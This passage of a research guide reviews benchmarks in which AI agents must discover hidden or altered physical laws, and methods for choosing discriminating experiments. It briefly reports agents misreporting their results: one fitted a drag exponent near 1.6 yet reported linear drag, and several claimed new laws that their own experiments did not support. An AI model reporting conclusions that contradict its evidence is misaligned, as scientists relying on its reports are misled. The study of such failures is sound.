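8. Do not treat the rate as the probability that a new formula is right. A program that recovers 29% of a benchmark's formulas may recover nearly all short laws and almost no long ones. For a better estimate, simulate several plausible laws with the same inputs and noise as your own data, and count how often the program recovers them.

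## Read tests in which AI systems must find a hidden law

Some tests place an AI system in a simulated world whose law only the examiners know, and many let the system run its own experiments there. The best tests score the system's predictions separately from whether it found the true mechanism, so they show how often good predictions come from a wrong law.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict where planets go next. It learned from the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move.

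The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity. A network that already represented motion in Newton's terms should need few examples to learn to predict the force on a planet, so they trained it briefly on this new task. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. The network predicted the force poorly at the remaining positions.

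Next they trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used PySR to turn its predictions into a formula. The right answer was F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include the distance.

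As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the two most similar examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

They also trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. The researchers conclude that the network uses separate rules of thumb for separate tasks rather than a single law.

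### Objections to the force test

The orbits may not contain enough information to pass the force test. A planet's acceleration depends on the mass of its star but barely on its own, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit under very different forces. The planets' masses in the simulation ranged over a factor of 10,000, and the control program had those masses but the network did not.

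Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. They included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. They also repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies move and their motion reveals the ratio of the masses. PySR still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces in each orbit to the largest one, so the planet's mass did not matter. The network therefore failed even when it had the necessary information, though the five strange formulas alone would be weaker evidence of this than they appear.

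Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the network had no initial information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear formula for reading a coordinate from its code had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or forces.

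They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. They could read the force almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that used only two, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the longer memory had learned something closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's. It also predicted the orbits better, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have favored the less Newtonian one.

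Their success depended on already knowing Newton's law. They limited the network to two positions because, under that law, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. This holds only because every orbit in their data had a star of the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in the original test, two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly the star pulls.

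*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) objects to the extra training itself because it changes the network being tested. In a replication of the orbit test, the correlation between the network's internal activity and the physics was 0.94 before that training and −0.03 after. With a probe that left the network unchanged, the correlation stayed above 0.85 in 50 tests on unfamiliar orbits.

Reading a quantity from a network shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues defend their method with this argument, since researchers can often read several incompatible descriptions from the same network. A network may contain enough information to calculate a force and still fail to use it when learning a new task, so both results can be true. Neither result helps much in the search for an unknown law. The researchers who found force inside a network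 could do so only because they already knew to look for it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* adds that a network with 109 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and that a larger one might succeed. The original paper includes a small trial of three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and most of their predictions were poor. The trial used five solar systems, which is too few to settle whether a larger model would succeed, and much stronger models have appeared since.

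### NewtonBench and its altered laws

In newer tests, the AI system is told that there is a law to find and chooses its own experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one such test, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its designers altered familiar laws while keeping the units consistent, so an agent can't succeed by recalling the textbook versions. In a gravity task, for example, the agent picks two masses and a distance, receives the resulting force, and has to work out how the altered law differs from the real one.

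Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three language models on it in November 2026, without noise. They added software called Epistemic Compass, which keeps a record of the hypotheses tried and the evidence for and against each. The best overall result was 72.1%, from Muse-Glimmer-30B. Its success rate varied greatly with the difficulty of the equation and of the system that contained it:

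| | Easy equation | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on its own | 94.4% | 90.3% | 70.8% |
| Law inside a simple system | 97.2% | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| Law inside a complex system | 83.3% | 61.1% | 16.7% |

The highest score on hard equations in complex systems was 17.6%, from Gemini-3.7-Flash, which scored only 53.0% overall. Most real measurements resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top one, because laboratories seldom measure the output of one law in isolation. The extra software raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's overall score by less than six percentage points, from 66.5%.

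The benchmark is easier than real discovery in two ways. The agent knows in advance which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, and the measurements are perfect unless an experimenter adds noise. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which the leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks and even slight noise halved their performance.

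*LLM-AutoSciLab*, like LLM-SRBench, uses a language model as a judge that ignores the values of fitted constants. If the judge treated an exponent as a fitted constant, it would accept ordinary inverse-square gravity in a world where the exponent is different, which is the mistake that an altered law should expose.

### Predictions and explanations in DiscoverPhysics

In NewtonBench, the agent has to find a formula that relates known quantities. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds in which the agent must also identify the kind of mechanism at work. Some worlds contain invisible particles, several species of particle that affect one another differently, or an extra dimension. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses.

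The agent places test particles, chooses their starting speeds and charges, and receives their positions at the times it requests, with about 5% noise. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. An attempt passes only if the predictions are accurate enough and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a rubric the researchers wrote.

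They tested 11 models, five times in each world. The two strongest are shown here with the best model whose weights are public:

| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 had one fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's prediction error but passed only eight worlds to Claude's eleven. A gap of three worlds is small, and the two models' average explanation scores differ by less than their margins of error. Varying the number of rounds gives stronger evidence that better predictions need not come with better explanations. With more than four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, while Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both. Wiemann and colleagues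 interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust its parameters.

The prediction requirement is also looser than it sounds. An attempt can pass with an error just under 0.1 in the table. That figure is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the motion, so its square root gives the typical error, about 32% of the spread in the particles' positions. The typical error was about 4% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Opus 4.7.

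The column for five attempts counts a world as passed if any of the five succeeded. The examiners know which attempt was right, but a scientist with five different explanations of a real system does not. The rate for one attempt, about one world in four for the best model, is therefore a better guide to how much to trust a single answer.

Both leading models failed mostly in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles, three species or an extra dimension. As in equation discovery, an agent that overlooks an invisible particle has to attribute the particle's pull to something else, and a flexible formula can absorb part of the error. The researchers blame most failures on too little experimentation. In one run, the agent requested positions at too few moments to discover that the force changed over time.

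A newer model also made better predictions without giving better explanations. When Yu and colleagues added Epistemic Compass to Gemini-3.7-Flash, its prediction error in DiscoverPhysics fell from 0.121 to 0.012, but its explanation score also fell, from 0.539 to 0.506. The share of worlds it passed in three attempts rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. Those percentages fit a test on only 11 worlds, with passes rising from two to four, so they are not directly comparable with the results for all 22.

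### Right predictions from the wrong law, and the reverse

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a small, unfinished study from September 2026 that scores prediction and mechanism independently. It pairs familiar laws with slightly altered versions. An agent built on Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to return an equation. Chauhan tested the equation's predictions on a continuation of the same motion and on motion from a new starting point, allowing up to 10% error. A separate program compared the equation's form with that of the true law.

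Chauhan had planned 60 trials and attempted 23. Of these, 20 graded trials involved altered laws:

| What changed | Trials | Predicted well | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag: force grows as speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gravity: force falls as distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring: force grows as stretch to the power 1.3, not 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum: an extra dependence on angle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
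| Two other families | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Only two of the 20 trials did both. With so few trials, the percentages mean little, but the two kinds of mismatch have clear physical explanations.

The wrong drag law can predict well over a narrow range of speeds, where it is hard to distinguish from the true one. For example, an object that starts at speed 1 and slows according to v′ = −v^1.6 has a speed of 0.46 after one unit of time. Linear drag, v′ = −0.78v, gives the same speed at that time, and the two speeds never differ by more than about 0.03 before then, well within a tolerance of 10% of the starting speed. At a speed of 10, the true law gives a deceleration of about 40 and the linear law gives 7.8, so one trial at that speed would distinguish them.

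In one of the drag trials, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. Despite this evidence, it reported linear drag because that was simpler. The linear equation passed both prediction tests, with errors of 2.3% and 8.4%, so the mistake did not show up in the prediction score.

Gravity has the opposite difficulty, because an agent can find the right form of the equation and still fail the prediction test. Under an inverse-square law, a planet's closest point to its star stays in the same place from one orbit to the next. With an exponent of 2.3, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 70° each time. One agent used this movement to reject the exponent 2 and obtain 2.30. But small errors in the other constants build up over many orbits. If the agent overestimates the strength of gravity by 1%, it predicts that a planet on a circular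 orbit will go round about 3% too fast. After five orbits the predicted planet is a seventh of a turn ahead, and its position is wrong by almost the radius of the orbit. Chauhan suggests this build-up as a plausible cause of the failures, but worked out that explanation after the results were in.

A long forecast is a poor test of whether an orbital law has the right form, because errors build up over time. Comparing the predicted acceleration with the true one at many separate positions would avoid this problem. For drag, a wider range of speeds would help more than a longer recording.

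The study can't show that familiar laws misled the agent. Only two trials with unaltered laws were complete, and the study didn't compare the agent with a program that lacks knowledge of physics. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether each table contained enough information to identify the altered law, so the failures with the spring could have come from the data as easily as from the agent.

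One of the remaining families had a design flaw that allowed a second answer besides the intended one. Several agents independently found a conserved quantity that Chauhan had not meant to include, and it fit the data to within the noise. Chauhan kept those trials in the totals but drew no conclusions about mechanisms from them.

### Old laws, new laws and altered ones

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that examines the effect of familiarity more directly. It uses 20 classical laws, plus 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each has an original and an altered version. Under the strict standard, an agent succeeds only if its formula matches the true one exactly and all its predictions fall within tolerance.

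Given the results of four preset experiments, nine models recovered on average 58.6% of the original classical laws and none of the altered ones. They recovered 21.3% of the original recent relations and 8.9% of the altered ones. When models could choose their own experiments, the best one, GPT-6 Astra, recovered 16.7% of the altered recent relations but only 1.7% of the altered classical laws (one success in 60 runs).

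Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep the models from accepting altered ones. The small amount of data is probably also part of the explanation. A huge number of formulas fit the results of four experiments, so an agent that returns exactly the right classical law must be relying heavily on what it already knew. For an altered law, that knowledge gives the wrong answer, and the four results may not be enough to identify the right one. The researchers checked that the original and altered equations fail each other's prediction tests, which shows that the two laws differ, but an agent also has to rule out every other formula.

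In the same study, some agents gave good explanations but submitted wrong predictors. A language model scored each explanation on whether it described the effects of the inputs correctly, made a valid comparison and stayed within the evidence. An agent could do well on all three by correctly reporting that a force weakens with distance, yet submit a formula with the wrong exponent. The equation therefore still needs to be checked when the explanation scores well.

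### Exploration without an assigned question

In all these tests, someone tells the agent what to investigate. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that help. Their system, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room where it can push, throw and carry balls and boxes, and build instruments. The only instruction is to explore freely, for up to 100 turns. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law differs from ours. In one room, a force drives a red ball north but pauses whenever the agent pushes or throws something.

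A report counts as a discovery if it states the altered law correctly, including when it applies, and if the agent's own experiments support everything it claims. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models made none.

The separate scores show two kinds of failure. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of runs, but it stated the full law correctly in only 19.0%. In one room, it correctly reported that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the attraction changed with distance or whether it affected other red balls. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, yet none of its reports passed the check on evidence. A correct law without supporting experiments may be a lucky guess, and outside a simulation nobody could tell that it was correct.

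In its best runs, GPT-6 Astra experimented carefully. After seeing a red and a blue ball change colour when they collided, it considered whether the balls exchange colours or each flips to the other colour. It then made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red. In the room with the pausing force, it interrupted its planned tests to investigate why the red ball had started moving. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar event there but continued with its planned tests.

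Giving GPT-6 Astra an explicit task and a clue raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. A limit of 500 turns did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. Without the option to build instruments, its rate fell to 4.8%. These differences amount to a few runs out of 42, so only large effects would be reliable.

The room with ordinary physics is a useful control. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36%) for claiming a new law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. One model decided that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push. A test that always contains a hidden law can't detect this kind of error.

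The other 11 models may have scored zero partly because a single unsupported claim fails a report. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the only two explorers that passed the evidence check in more than 20% of runs were also OpenAI models. Those two may report more carefully, or the judge may give higher scores to a familiar style. Human experts could settle this by grading a sample of the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

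### How far the scores carry over to real science

Simulated worlds leave out much of what makes experiments difficult. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs contain few particles, a little random noise and no faulty instruments. People also designed every hidden law, usually by modifying a known one, so success is weak evidence that an agent could find a mechanism nobody has thought of.

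In another respect, altered physics is harder than real science. An agent that insists on inverse-square gravity loses points in these worlds, though it would nearly always be right in a real laboratory. A low score on altered classical laws may therefore mean that the agent holds on to familiar laws against the evidence, but it doesn't measure how the agent would perform on an ordinary unsolved problem, where background knowledge helps.

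Scores on one simulated test are a poor guide even to scores on another. Using the same software and model (Gemini-3.7-Flash), Yu and colleagues recovered 90.1% of the rate laws in a simulated test of enzyme reactions but only 53.0% of the laws in NewtonBench.

A rubric also rewards agreement with the description its writer had in mind. If an agent attributes some motion to an altered force and the rubric lists invisible particles, the agent fails, even when no experiment it could run would distinguish the two explanations. Yang and colleagues avoid this by accepting any mechanism that predicts the same results under every permitted intervention. This rule is fairer, and other tests could adopt it.

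A program can most easily replace a language-model judge when the answer is an equation, because it can compare that equation with the true one, as in Chauhan's study, but explanations in words still need a reader. In DiscoverPhysics, a Claude model judged another Claude model against its competitors. Wiemann and colleagues argue that simple favouritism is unlikely, because the judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the agents had two, four or eight rounds. They accept that several different judges would be better.

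The mismatch between prediction and mechanism depends less on these details. It appeared with different models, worlds and scoring methods. Simple calculations show why it happens for drag and gravity. Real experiments have more noise and more unmeasured variables, so there is no reason to expect the mismatch to be rarer there.

A laboratory that plans to use an AI agent can adapt the simulation check from the previous section by letting the agent request its own experiments. Some of the simulated systems should contain a variable that the instrument cannot measure, and some should contain nothing new, as a control for false discoveries.

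## Choose experiments that separate the remaining candidates

An agent that requests its own experiments needs a rule for choosing them, as does a researcher who still has several candidate laws after earlier checks. Suppose F = av and F = bv² both remain as candidates for the drag force on a small object moving at speed v. One measurement at speed 1 gave a force of 1, in suitable units, so both laws fit with a = b = 1. At speed 2 they predict forces of 2 and 4, so measuring there is more useful than measuring again at speed 1.

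The general procedure is:

1. List the candidates and fit each one to all the data so far. Include every formula near the top of the ranking and any rival that the feature-matrix check turned up.
2. For each experiment you could run, compute what each candidate predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Run the experiment that best separates the candidates for its cost.
4. Refit the candidates and drop any whose errors are too large for noise to explain.
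5. Repeat until one candidate remains, or until no available experiment would separate those that do. In the second case, report them all. If no candidate fits, reject the whole list and look for new laws.

A difference smaller than the noise can still be measurable, because averaging n readings divides the random error by √n. If the difference is half the noise, averaging 36 readings reduces the random error to a third of the difference. Averaging does not reduce an error in the instrument's calibration.

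### Scores for comparing experiments

The simplest score for an experiment is the squared difference between two candidates' predictions, (f₁ − f₂)², and the researcher runs the experiment with the largest score. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) traces this method to Hunter and Reiner (1965). With more than two candidates, the researcher adds up the squared differences over all pairs.

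This score can mislead because it leaves out refitting. Suppose drag is really linear and we are planning two measurements from scratch, at speeds up to 2. With a = b = 1, the predictions differ most at speed 2. But if we take both readings there, each gives a force of 2, and F = bv² fits them perfectly with b = 1/2. Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion of 1975, T-optimality, allows for this. The researcher assumes that one law, f₁, is true and chooses the speeds vᵢ that maximise

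T = min over b of Σ (f₁(vᵢ) − bvᵢ²)²,

which is the squared error that remains after the best choice of b. For readings at speeds 1 and 2, the best b is 9/17 and T is 0.24. For two readings at speed 2, T is zero.

T-optimality suits choosing between two specified laws when earlier data have already given good estimates of their constants. The researcher has to decide which law to treat as true and, as *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) points out, fix its constants in advance. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) notes that when one linear model is a special case of another, T-optimal experiments usually cover too few conditions to estimate all the constants of the larger model.

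Box and Hill objected in 1967 that a large difference means little if the predictions themselves are uncertain. A later score by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti takes account of this. For one measured quantity and two laws it is

D = (2s² + (f₁ − f₂)²) / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s is the noise in a reading and s₁ and s₂ are the total uncertainties of the two predictions, including noise. If D is not clearly above 1, the experiment can't separate the laws. In the drag example, an error in the reading at speed 1 becomes an error twice as large in the linear law's prediction at speed 2, and four times as large in the other's. With noise of 0.1, D at speed 2 is 18. With noise of 0.5 it is only 0.8, although the predictions still differ by four times the noise.

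Fisher information has a different purpose, which is to measure how precisely an experiment would determine the constants of a law whose form is already known. For one constant θ and noise s,

I = Σ (∂f/∂θ)² / s².

For F = av the derivative is v, so a reading at speed 2 gives four times as much information about a as a reading at speed 1. With several constants, I becomes a matrix, and the researcher has to reduce it to one number. A-optimal designs minimise the sum of the constants' variances, and D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the region in which the constants probably lie. Fisher information is the natural choice once the form of the law is settled, or when the rivals are special cases of one formula, such as av + bv². If the formula is not linear in its constants, however, I depends on their true values, which the experiment is supposed to find.

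Expected information gain works directly with the probabilities of the candidates. For an experiment ξ with outcome y, it is

EIG(ξ) = E[ln p(y|m, ξ) − ln p(y|ξ)],

averaged over the candidates m and the outcomes that each predicts. If four laws are equally likely, an experiment that splits them cleanly into two pairs gains 0.69 nats. One that separates a single law from the other three gains 0.56, and one for which all four agree gains nothing. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, favour this measure over Fisher information because it averages over everything still uncertain and stays consistent as results arrive. It is the best choice with many candidates and poorly known constants. Its main cost is computation, since every imagined outcome needs its own probability calculation. Picking the best experiment one step at a time can also miss a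 pair of experiments that would be better together.

### When the true law is not on the list

These scores compare the candidates with one another, so a high score is no evidence that any of them is right. Suppose the candidates are straight lines, y = a + bx, for x between −1 and 1, but the true law is y = x². Rainforth and colleagues note that for linear models, measurements at the ends of the range always give the most information about the coefficients. A program that chooses experiments by information gain will therefore measure at −1 and 1, get y = 1 both times, and find that the line y = 1 fits perfectly. A measurement at x = 0 would refute that line, but the program would never make one, however many times it repeated the procedure.

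If the list of candidates omits the true mechanism, more data lead to a confident wrong answer. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) restates the standard result that Bayesian inference then settles on the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the truth. The chosen experiments may also be less useful than they looked, because the program computed their value from the wrong model (*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2026). Other ways of scoring experiments can reduce the damage. In the tests of *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), a modified information gain did about as well as the usual one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments likely to expose a model's failure.

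Two simpler precautions work with any score. One is to run some experiments at conditions spread across the whole range, whatever the scores are. The other is to check whether each candidate's errors are consistent with the noise, as well as comparing it with its rivals. For a correct law with k fitted constants and known noise, the sum of squared errors over N readings, divided by the noise variance, should be about N − k. With 12 readings and two constants that is 10, and a correct law would exceed 18.3 only about 5% of the time. Olofsson and colleagues point out that this test can reject every candidate, whereas Box and Hill's ranking always puts one first.

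### The rank condition

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, combine the choice of experiments with rules for stopping and refusing. Their software, CARTOGRAPH, starts from a library of models that share most of their terms and disagree about the rest. Let a be the list of coefficients of the disputed terms. Each experiment adds one or more rows to a matrix H, and the results are

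y = Ha + noise.

Without noise, the results uniquely determine a if and only if H has full column rank, meaning that a weighted sum of its columns is zero only when all the weights are zero.

Suppose the disputed terms are x and x³, so that y = a₁x + a₂x³. An experiment at x = 1 gives the row (1, 1), and one at x = −1 gives (−1, −1). The two columns are identical, so the rank is 1 and the results determine only a₁ + a₂. An experiment at x = 2 adds the row (2, 8) and raises the rank to 2. If y is 5 at x = 1 and 22 at x = 2, then a₁ + a₂ = 5 and 2a₁ + 8a₂ = 22, so a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2.

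Adding x = 1.1 instead would also give full rank, but it would be a poor experiment. Shah and Kartik bound the error in the coefficients by the total measurement error divided by the smallest singular value of H, provided no direction is left out. That singular value is about 1 with x = 2, so measurement errors do not grow, but it is about 0.12 with x = 1.1, so they can grow eightfold.

This is the feature-matrix check again, but the researcher can run it before the experiments because the rows depend only on the planned conditions. For laws that are not linear in the disputed coefficients, CARTOGRAPH computes the rows from a linear approximation near the current fit, so its conclusions hold only near that fit.

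In each round, CARTOGRAPH finds the combinations of coefficients that H leaves undetermined and picks the experiment expected to reduce their total variance most. The more obvious rule, picking the experiment where the models disagree most, may only remeasure combinations that earlier experiments already determined. Shah and Kartik tested both rules on a simulated chain of reactions, with eight possible experiments and 144 trials for each number of disputed terms. With two disputed terms, both rules picked the best experiment 44% of the time. With eight, CARTOGRAPH picked it 65% of the time and the disagreement rule 2%. A third rule, expected information gain, did about as well as CARTOGRAPH, at 63%.

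Those figures probably exaggerate the difference. Picking one of the eight experiments at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. The disagreement rule did worse than that, which suggests that it works unusually badly on this system. The 144 trials also cover only six underlying laws, repeated with different noise.

### The rule for refusing

Full rank shows that the experiments can distinguish the candidates in the library, but not that the library contains the true law. CARTOGRAPH therefore also divides the best-fitting model's error by the size of the data's main features. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, it names no model and withdraws any it has already named. Shah and Kartik set the threshold near the 95th percentile of a correct model's error.

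They tried the rule on simulated drug concentrations, with a library of three standard models and a threshold of 0.25. Three of the simulated drugs behaved in ways no model in the library could represent, such as elimination that slows when the body is saturated. In each case the software selected a model in the first rounds and later withdrew it, with final ratios of 0.26 to 0.34. For a control that the library could represent, the final ratio was 0.13 and the software kept its model. The margin is thin, since a threshold of 0.30 would have accepted one wrong model and 0.35 all three. A common alternative raises an alarm when the best model's predictions are uncertain. It never raised one in these tests, because a wrong model's predictions can have low uncertainty.

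Real data gave a less clear result. Shah and Kartik applied a version of the rule to 40 successes originally reported by A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes new materials. The rule flagged all four claims that later analysis had found inconclusive, but also four of the 36 that the analysis had confirmed. A simpler rule, based only on how much of each sample was the intended material, flagged the same numbers. Shah and Kartik also took 96 recordings of oral doses from a US Environmental Protection Agency database of how chemical levels in the body change over time. For 88 of them, at least one of the three library models failed to fit, so the refusal rule may matter more in practice than the choice of experiment.

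### LLM-IDEA and changing the kind of experiment

A researcher can also get stuck because every experiment of the available kind leaves the same question open. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a system in October 2026 that tests for this. Language-model agents propose laws and experiments, and ordinary software judges them. For the current law, the software computes how much each prediction changes when each constant changes slightly, and finds the rank of the resulting matrix. There are three possible verdicts:

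- If the rank is full, the data can determine the constants, and the agents should keep searching for a better law.
- If it is not, but some experiment of the same kind would raise it, the agents should run that experiment.
- If some combination of constants has no effect on any experiment of that kind, the agents should change the kind of experiment or report only the combinations that the data determine.

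Drugs taken by mouth illustrate the third verdict. The blood concentration depends on the fraction of the dose absorbed, F, and the volume in which the drug spreads, V, only through their ratio, F/V. In the test, 24 blood samples over 24 hours determined three of the model's four constants. Taking four times as many samples, or continuing for 72 hours, still determined only three. An injection into a vein, for which F is 1, determined all four, and pharmacologists use it for this reason.

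The verdicts assume that the proposed equation has the right form, and they hold only near the current values of the constants. For the oral drug, swapping the rates of absorption and elimination gives exactly the same curve if F changes to match, and the software could not detect this second solution. The first version of the software could also have stopped too early. In y = b³x², for instance, a slight change in b has no first-order effect when b = 0, but a single measurement still determines b. The current version checks nearby values and does not certify such cases.

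The main test was a simulation of two bodies with hidden charges, which affect the motion only through their product. The agents inferred a hidden property in all eight runs when they saw several pairs of bodies with different charges, but in one of eight when they saw a single pair, for which the product never varied.

This result is weak evidence about the agents' ability. Under the second protocol, the researchers told the agents that the pairs differed in an unobserved property and gave them better tools for fitting. Runs with a single pair could not pass the main test for that property. In follow-up runs, agents with the varied pairs but not the tools reached the same overall standard in two of eight runs, and agents with the tools but not the varied pairs did so in one of eight. The agents also did not choose the protocol themselves. In a separate trial, a language model had to choose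 between a new starting position and a set of pairs with different charges, and it made the useful choice in three of five attempts.

The diagnosis is more convincing, because it needs no language model and gave the known answers on textbook systems. When Shetty and Braga-Neto ran it on 62 standard test equations, the initial data determined all the constants in 60. One exception was a circuit in which three constants appear only in two combinations, so no starting state could separate them. They also audited DiscoverPhysics and found two worlds that reward a distinction no permitted experiment can make.

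### How other agents choose

| System | Chooses the experiment with | If no candidate fits well | Can conclude that no experiment of this kind will help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARTOGRAPH | the largest expected fall in uncertainty about disputed terms | refuses to name a model | no |
| LLM-IDEA | the most additional constants determined | agents propose new laws | yes |
| *Model Discovery Agent* | the most disagreement, weighted by the candidates' probabilities | a language model proposes new laws | no |
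| *LLM-AutoSciLab* | the most disagreement among current hypotheses | a language model proposes new laws | no |

*Model Discovery Agent* uses disagreement among candidates to approximate expected information gain. It can also add candidates, which partly addresses the problem of an incomplete list. In one simulated enzyme reaction, it requested new laws because the fit was still poor after 15 experiments, and the error dropped sharply when one of them became the leading candidate. But it is scored on its predictions, not on whether it recovers the true mechanism. For another reaction, it returned the true rate law multiplied by three extra factors and still passed because the error was small enough.

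*LLM-AutoSciLab* switches from separating hypotheses to refining one of them when the same hypothesis keeps ranking first on resampled data. On 57 simulated enzyme reactions, it found the right form of the law in 35%, compared with 32% for ordinary Bayesian experimental design. The ordinary method did better on textbook reactions (78% against 56%) but found none of the laws outside the textbook families, where *LLM-AutoSciLab* found 43%. This pattern is expected from a method with a fixed list of candidates. However, the ordinary method's percentages are consistent with a total of 38 reactions rather than 57, with only three in the hardest group, so the two sets of results don't seem to cover the same tasks.

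### Do chosen experiments beat random ones?

Chosen experiments are clearly better than random ones for estimating constants. For each test equation, Shetty and Braga-Neto used several rules to choose from the same 11 possible experiments, then fitted the constants to noisy results. The median error was 0.0016 for A-optimal choices, 0.0028 for choosing by disagreement and 0.0088 for random choices. In Shah and Kartik's seven drug simulations, CARTOGRAPH identified the model in an average of 1.1 rounds, compared with 2.8 for random choice.

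The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement rules help find the form of an unknown law. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) compared two such rules with random choice on NewtonBench, using two older language models. On tasks of medium difficulty with a code interpreter, each disagreement rule recovered 10 of 24 laws with either model, while random choice recovered 9 with one model and 11 with the other. Random choice left larger numerical errors, 0.21 to 0.26 compared with 0.12 to 0.19. Every run began with systematic readings that varied one input at a time, and runs averaged only about nine readings in total, so the systematic readings may have provided most of the information about the law's form.

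*LLM-AutoSciLab* reports a much larger advantage on simulated gene networks, where the agent raises or lowers the activity of chosen genes. The agent recovered 14 of 45 networks exactly, while random sampling recovered one. The two methods may differ in more than how they choose experiments, but results also fell substantially when the researchers removed only the rule for choosing experiments.

Both findings make sense if the advantage depends on how rare the useful experiments are. If half of all possible experiments would separate the candidates, five random ones have a 97% chance of including at least one that does, but if only one in 50 would, the chance is 10%. Almost any change of mass or distance tests a force law, but a particular link between genes may show only under one combination of changes. A researcher can estimate the share of useful experiments by simulating the candidates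 under random conditions, and can skip the elaborate scoring if that share is high.

### When nobody can intervene

Researchers can't push a star or rerun an ice age with less carbon dioxide, but they can still use the scores to choose what to observe. Whether H has full rank depends on which conditions occurred, regardless of who or what produced them.

Natural variation often supplies the missing conditions. A single planet on a circular orbit is consistent with both gravity and a spring-like force, but a second planet at a different distance can distinguish them. A spring-like force would give both planets the same orbital period, whereas under gravity the period grows as distance to the power 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so gravity predicts a period of 11.9 years, which matches observation. The comparison assumes that one law governs both planets. Sometimes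 the right conditions occur only briefly. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to test general relativity, which predicted that starlight would be deflected by 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian value.

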